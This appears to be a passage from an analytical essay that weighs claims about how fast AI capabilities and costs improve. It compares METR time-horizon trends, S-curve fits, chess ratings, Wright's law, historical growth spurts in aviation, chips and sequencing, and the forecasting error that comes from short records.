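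METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across useful work, so a gap between its test and real work doesn't by itself contradict its trend. A widening gap would be more serious, because it would mean that horizons grow by a smaller factor on real work than on the test. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tasks, whereas OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can now complete longer work but haven't become much more reliable on short work.

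### "Over three times more capable each year"

The length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time has doubled every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth per year, since 2^(12/7) is 3.3, and would give a factor of more than 1,000 in six years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) calculate both figures correctly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, but they apply the growth in task length to AI as a whole, writing that AI systems become over three times more capable each year.

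Their article also measures capability with a score across ten areas of human cognition, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. The table compares the two models by this score and by time horizon.

| Measure | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Score across ten cognitive areas | 2.1× | 1.4 |
| Odds implied by that score | 3.6× | 1.7 |
| 80% time horizon, from the projections of O'Neill and colleagues | 25× | 3.8 |
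| 50% time horizon, METR's January 2026 table | 61× | 5.5 |

Nothing about the two models makes one row the true measure of capability. The seven-month figure is also an average since 2019, and applying the same reasoning to METR's rate since 2024 would make AI 17 times more capable each year. O'Neill and colleagues do caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

Some writers describe AI's growth as unprecedented and compare several of its doubling times with the two years of Moore's law. Training compute doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, which is a factor of 4.0 to 5.3 a year. The smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size every three months, a factor of 16 a year. These rates all exceed the 1.41 a year of Moore's law, but they measure different kinds of quantity. Training compute grew mainly because developers spent more, and neither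 training compute nor task length measures output per unit of input.

Task length has grown much more slowly per dollar of training cost than in absolute terms. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, so when task length doubled every seven months, task length per dollar hardly changed. When it doubled every four months, task length per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which is still faster than Moore's law. Dividing by training cost removes much of the growth that came from larger budgets, but the measure is imperfect because a developer pays that cost once and can then use the model for any number of tasks.

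### The S-curve hypothesis

Some researchers doubt that the time horizon is growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models up to November 2025. Such a curve looks exponential at first, then straightens and levels off. On the fitted curve, growth in minutes per year starts to slow at the inflection point, 6 June 2025.

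Ge and colleagues' curve fits better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but the comparison favors their curve because they chose it to minimize error in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a recent model's horizon by half an hour adds a large error, while missing GPT-2's by a factor of ten adds almost none, because its horizon was only seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss is far larger. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

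Later results are evidence against this curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling should be about three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same set of tasks within the year. Newer models have reached 12 hours, at least 16 hours and about a working week, though on different tasks and with wide margins of error.

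Ge and colleagues also propose a subtler model that is harder to reject. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the reasoning that developers began to train in 2024. The first curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no plateau yet. But a few months is a short test, and the new tasks make it hard to compare the latest horizons with the forecast.

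The model's main idea fits the history of other technologies, such as jet engines, which took over as propellers reached their limit. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off. Growth in METR's time horizons has instead sped up since 2023, which is consistent with the model only if new components keep arriving, as reasoning did. In that case, continued growth depends on future inventions, which a curve fitted to past horizons cannot predict.

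METR generally answers proposals for an S-curve by saying that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that the early part of such a curve reveals almost nothing about its ceiling. Small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a plateau, but continued exponential growth isn't a safe forecast either, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

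### Chess ratings

Chess offers a much longer record of machine ability on an open-ended scale. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should score

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. An advantage of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 191 points mean odds of 3 to 1. A rating has no natural zero, and as Douglas and Verstyuk note, it measures strength relative to other players.

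Traditional chess programs gained strength by looking further ahead. Each extra move by one side multiplies the number of positions to examine by a roughly constant factor, so the depth a program can reach rises only with the logarithm of its computer's speed. Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, tested versions that differed only in depth and found that each extra move added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. Exponentially faster hardware therefore added a roughly steady number of points a year, and better programs added more.

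Douglas and Verstyuk report that computer-chess performance doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. If performance means the odds of beating a fixed opponent, each doubling adds 120 rating points, so programs gained 40 to 48 points a year. This progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds, which grew 26% to 32% a year.

The two AI scales are related in the same way. The logarithm of the time horizon in METR's formula corresponds to a chess rating, as does the capability score in the ECI. Naam reports that among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five ECI points. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 7 to 8 a year, close to METR's four-month doubling. Steady progress on the ECI and exponential growth in task length are therefore largely two descriptions of the same trend, but AI looks faster if only task length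 is compared with Moore's law than if the ECI is.

Steady gains in rating can still change results quickly. A program's expected score against a human champion rises from 24% when it is rated 200 points below the champion to 76% when it is rated 200 points above. At 45 points a year, that rise takes about nine years, after decades in which the program almost always lost.

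## Fast early growth in young technologies

Most older technologies in these comparisons have decades of records, while AI's highest rates of improvement cover less than four years. A long average includes slow years as well as fast ones, so comparing it with a short burst can exaggerate AI's lead. One remedy is to compare technologies at the same age, and another is to compare the best five or ten years of each.

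### Why young technologies can improve quickly

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles, and doubling is easier when little has been made. Suppose the learning rate is 20%. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost falls 20% a year, so output per dollar grows by a factor of 1.25. If cumulative production grows 7% a year, doubling takes about ten years, and cost falls only about 2% a year.

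This slowdown happens even if output never drops. If yearly output is constant, cumulative production after t years grows at the rate 1/t. If output grows at rate g from the start, the rate is

g/(1 − exp(−gt))

Multiplying this by the exponent b in Wright's law gives k. The table shows the growth factors for a learning rate of 20% (b = 0.32).

| Years since production began | Constant output | Output grows 7% a year | Output doubles every year |
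|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.25 |

A product whose output grows slowly therefore improves much faster at two years old than at 40. When output doubles every year, the effect of youth is small and soon disappears. Sales of AI computing power more than double every year, so by this formula AI's youth adds little to its rate of improvement.

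An industry's age still matters indirectly, because output can grow that fast only while the industry is small compared with what its customers can spend. Google's growth has already slowed, with its monthly token count rising 49-fold in the year to April 2025 and then at a rate of about 7-fold a year over the next six months. At the 27% learning rate estimated earlier, which is very uncertain, this slowdown would eventually reduce the yearly fall in price from about 6-fold to 2.5-fold.

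Young technologies also have more obvious faults to fix. The AI Impacts post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the first version of a major invention is almost always terrible. Its builders focus on making it work at all and ignore improvements that would be easy to find. For example, the bomber that Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 was modified for range at the expense of nearly everything else. Once a device exists, engineers can see what to improve, and performance often starts doubling faster. The post presents this pattern as tentative and lists computer hardware as an exception, because its progress stayed smooth when the underlying technology changed.

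Technologies can improve significantly in cost and performance before anyone produces them commercially. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examine 13 such cases and attribute the gains to deliberate research, which created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller. Wright's law, which relates falling costs to doublings of cumulative output, can't explain these gains because there was no commercial output.

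Much of the progress in language models is early growth of this kind. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year covers 2012 to 2023, and developers sold relatively little access to language models before ChatGPT appeared at the end of that period. Research on AI chips is different because the chips use transistors, which the industry had been mass-producing for half a century.

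### The fastest five and ten years

The next table gives some of the fastest stretches in the older series, with AI's nearest equivalents in the last two rows.

| Series | Five years | Growth factor | About ten years | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, speed record | 1908–1913 | 1.31 | 1906–1916 | 1.17 |
| Aircraft, longest flight | 1903–1908 | 3.4 | 1903–1913 | 2.3 |
| Integrated circuits, components per chip | 1959–1964 | 2.0 | 1959–1969 | 2.0 |
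| Computation per dollar | no estimate | | 1985–1995 | 2.1 |
| Genome sequencing per dollar | 2007–2012 | 4.3 | 2005–2015 | 2.5 |
| AI, cost of training to a fixed error | no estimate | | 2012–2023 | 3.6 |
| AI, price of GPT-3's level | 2021–2026 | at least 3.9 | no record yet | |

The integrated-circuit figures come from the fitted trend, a steady yearly doubling. The sequencing figures come from the genome institute's records. A genome cost about $9.0 million in April 2007 and $5,900 in April 2012.

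The figure for GPT-3 is a lower limit because the price record stops in October 2024, after a fall from $60 to $0.07 per million tokens. If the price had not fallen since then, the decline over the five years to November 2026 would average a factor of 3.9 a year. If it had kept falling at its earlier pace, the factor would be 10.5. AI's best five years on this measure were therefore somewhere between slightly slower than sequencing's and much faster.

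The training figure multiplies the 2.7 for algorithms by the 1.32 for chip performance per dollar, because the sequencing series also counts savings from every source. Measured by k, AI improved 1.4 times as fast over its decade as sequencing did over its own. But the uncertainty in the algorithm estimate alone means the combined factor could be anywhere from 2.4 to 8.4 a year, and at the lower end AI improved no faster than sequencing. If algorithms contributed 2.1 a year, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the combined factor is 2.8.

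Distance records in early flight are a useful precedent for METR's time horizon, since both measure how far a new machine gets before it has to stop. The longest flight of December 1903 covered 852 feet. Wilbur Wright flew about 77 miles at the end of 1908, and by the end of 1910 the record was about 363 miles. The distance grew by a factor of 3.0 a year over those seven years. METR's time horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 a year over the seven years from 2019, and it has grown faster since 2023.

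Growth factors are very sensitive to the starting value when a series begins near zero. The Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903 covered only 120 feet. Starting from that flight instead of their 852-foot flight later that day raises the annual growth factor in flight distance for 1903–1908 from 3.4 to 5.0. The choice of measure matters even more. The speed record grew by a factor of at most 1.31 a year over any five years, so someone who knew only the distances would have greatly overestimated how quickly aircraft were improving in other ways.

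Fast growth can also last for decades. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the greatest intensity of artificial light rose about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. That compounds to a factor of about 10^18. But these figures measure peak performance, not cost, and few people outside laboratories need light that intense.

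### Does age explain the rate?

Magee thinks a technology's age explains little about how fast it improves. In his 2008 workshop slides, he lists possible reasons why technologies improve at different rates and marks maturity as "empirically eliminated". He argues that the rates differ greatly from the start, and that many trade-off measures show no sign of a limit. Moore could see circuits improve tenfold in about three and a half years (a factor of 1.9 a year), while someone working on batteries or turbines would have needed about 40 years to see the same change (a factor of 1.06 a year).

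Magee makes the point in his slides without giving data, but solar panels support it. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars. The 1976 price given earlier is about $97 in the same dollars. Capacity per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 1.16 a year from 1956 to 1976, only slightly faster than the 1.14 a year from 1976 to 2013, when a watt cost $0.82. Nuclear power is a stronger counterexample to the idea that young technologies improve quickly. Its first commercial plant also opened in 1956, and nuclear electricity has since become two or three times more expensive in the United States.

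Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the most recent 4 to 16 years of each record. If progress slowed sharply as technologies aged, older data would be misleading and short records would give the best forecasts. Instead, errors shrank as the records got longer, roughly as they would if each technology had a constant underlying rate of improvement. The test could still miss a mild slowdown, because longer records also average out random variation. Many of the series also cover only 10 to 20 years and begin after commercial production did.

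Individual technologies do slow down. Components per chip doubled every year for 16 years and then about every two years. The amount of DNA sequenced per dollar grew by a factor of 2.5 a year in its best decade and 1.14 a year afterward. These cases don't contradict Magee, who asks why chips improve faster than batteries. Age may explain little of that difference and still affect how long a technology keeps its fastest pace.

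### New methods and sudden jumps

The airspeed record began rising faster again when aviation was more than 50 years old but supersonic jets were new. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, broke it in 1956, and 129 miles per hour a year afterwards. Relative to the records of the time, annual growth went from about 2% to 11%.

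AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in 38 such trends. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, it should reach 610 in five years. If it reaches 800 instead, the extra 190 equals 95 years of progress at the previous rate.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress. Twelve had a jump equal to more than a century of progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier data. AI Impacts chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a typical frequency.

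Grace, who led the work, noticed that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the first copper-oxide superconductors abruptly raised the record temperature in the 1980s, and the record then rose much faster than before. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, bursts of fast progress depend more on how recently engineers found a new method than on how old the field is.

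A jump can also come from one person's ambition or budget. The SS *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and shipbuilders took some forty years to surpass it. Egyptians built their tallest pyramids within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Neither case began a lasting period of faster growth. Both were records of size, so the recent growth of AI training budgets may resemble them more than progress in AI algorithms does.

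AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress in the two AI trends it studied. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in image recognition, although that trend was based on two years of competition results. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. However, measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them hard to find in fast trends. A chess program would have to gain about 450 rating points at once to be ten years ahead of a trend of 45 points a year. If a price falls tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would require a sudden ten-billion-fold drop. The lack of such jumps is therefore weak evidence about whether AI's progress is steady by ordinary standards.

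Grace also explains how smooth progress can look sudden. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners didn't average until around 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By 1919 aircraft could, and they crossed about four times as fast as a liner. In a record of Atlantic crossing speeds, those sixteen years of gradual improvement look like a single jump. AI tasks that require many correct steps can produce the same effect, because a model scores almost nothing until it can complete every step.

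### When AI's clock starts

Comparing AI with other technologies at the same age requires a start date for AI, and there are at least three candidates. The field got its name around the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. AlexNet made neural networks the leading approach to image recognition in 2012. GPT-3 was the first very large language model that many businesses could use, in 2020.

| Starting date | Age in 2026 | AI's growth factors since then | Other technologies at a similar age |
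|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | Chess programs' odds of winning: about 1.3 for decades | Aircraft speed: about 1.01; computation per dollar on CPUs: 1.03 |
| 2012 | 14 | Cost of training to a fixed error: 3.6 in the first 11 years | Components per chip: 2.0 in the first 16 years; solar panels: 1.16 in the first 20 |
| 2020 | 6 | Price of GPT-3's level: at least 3.9 since 2021 | Sequencing on parallel machines: 3.5 in the first 6 years; flight distance: 3.4 in the first 5 |

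An early starting date lowers AI's average rate of improvement over its lifetime, because it includes decades of slower progress. But it also makes the current rate look more unusual, since aircraft and ordinary processors had almost stopped improving on these measures by age 70. A late starting date raises the average by leaving only the fast years, but makes the current rate look less unusual, because several other technologies were also improving several-fold a year when they were that young.

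Dating AI and the other technologies by the same rule matters most. Koh and Magee would follow a function across every device that performs it, which favours the early date for AI. They would also count sequencing from the 1970s, so its fastest years would begin when it was about 30. Lienhard would restart the count when a different kind of device took over. That favours 2012 or 2020 for AI and, for sequencing, about 2005, when the first parallel machines went on sale. Treating AI as six years old while counting sequencing from the 1970s would mix the two rules and exaggerate AI's lead.

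The starting dates of older inventions are no clearer. In the comments on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader points out that the steam engine could date from Thomas Newcomen's machine or from steam-powered devices in antiquity, more than a thousand years earlier.

Large language models are young, but they run on integrated circuits, a technology that dates from about 1959. Any AI growth factor that includes cheaper hardware therefore combines progress in a young technology with progress in an old one. Removing hardware from the training figure lowers it from 3.6 to 2.7, still above the 2.0 of early integrated circuits.

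### Forecasting from three years of data

A short record gives a poor estimate of the underlying rate, even if that rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond describe cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) − k + n

Here y is the logarithm of cost, k is the improvement rate and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's improvement starts from the higher price. Under the more common method of fitting a straight line, the price returns to the line after each shock.

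The variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from having misjudged k. An error in the rate grows in proportion to τ, so its variance grows with τ², and more data reduces it. (Strictly, m is the number of yearly changes, so three of them require four annual prices.)

| Five-year forecast | From 3 years of data | From 30 years of data |
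|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (τ) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Misjudged rate (τ²/m) | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Total, in units of K² | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Typical error for solar panels (K = 0.15) | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.4 |
| Typical error for an AI price falling tenfold a year (K ≈ 0.9) | factor of 29 | factor of 9 |

Forecasts based on three years of data have a typical error about 1.5 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as forecasts based on 30 years. Most of the uncertainty with three years of data comes from not knowing the rate of improvement, while almost all of it with 30 years comes from future events.

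That calculation understates the uncertainty of forecasts from a short record because it treats K as known. Estimating K from the data multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is only 1.07 for 30 years of data and 3 for four years, but for three years the formula divides by zero. Three yearly changes can be almost identical by luck, which would make a volatile technology seem predictable. Farmer and Lafond also found that a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Allowing for this raises the variance by about half with three years of data and by about 70% with 30. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts using Wright's law usually have errors about as large.

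The value of K for AI in the table is an extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond found that, across their 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also less predictable. Transistors, with a k of 0.50, had a K of 0.24, while DNA sequencing, with a k of 0.84, had a K of 0.83. Extending their fitted curve to a k of 2.30 gives a K of about 0.9, but no technology in the data improved nearly that fast.

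Suppose a forecaster in that position expects the price to keep falling tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold in five years. One typical error either way gives a five-year range from about 3,400-fold to 2.9-million-fold, or about 5-fold to 20-fold a year. Even the lower rate is faster than the rate in sequencing's best five years. But the model assumes that the underlying rate stays constant, and much of the argument about AI is over whether it will.

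In the tests, forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve somewhat more slowly than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

### Picking the fastest window

People quote AI's most recent years partly because those years were fast. Under the random walk model, choosing a fast period inflates the measured rate even when the underlying rate is constant. Transistors improved by an average factor of 1.65 a year over 38 years. With Farmer and Lafond's value of K, luck alone would raise that factor to about 1.91 in the best of seven separate five-year periods. For solar panels, the same calculation raises the factor from 1.11 to about 1.20, which nearly doubles k.

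The effect is much larger for short periods in a volatile series. If an AI price fell tenfold a year on average, with a K of 0.9, the fastest of five years would show a fall of about 29-fold. Someone who could also choose among several benchmarks would find an even faster fall. Epoch AI's 900-fold yearly rate, based on seven months of prices, is an extreme example.

Readers can't apply a standard correction to growth measured over a recent window, because analysts sometimes have good reasons to choose that window. For example, METR's doubling time is shorter when measured from 2023 than from 2019, and developers began training models to reason step by step during the later period. But a reason found after the trend appears is weaker evidence than one stated in advance, and almost any period of fast progress in a technology has some new method to explain it.

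The choice to study AI is itself subject to selection bias. Someone looking for the fastest-improving technology in 2012 would probably have picked DNA sequencing, whose cost had just fallen about 1,500-fold in five years. From 2012 to 2022 the cost fell only about 11-fold, or by a factor of 1.27 a year. The older examples in the table of fastest windows have the same bias, since historians remember the technologies that took off. Farmer and Lafond's sample also favors technologies that improved, because they dropped 13 of their original 66 for lacking statistically significant improvement. Comparing AI with these peaks can show whether anything has ever improved as fast for as long, but not how fast a typical young technology improves.
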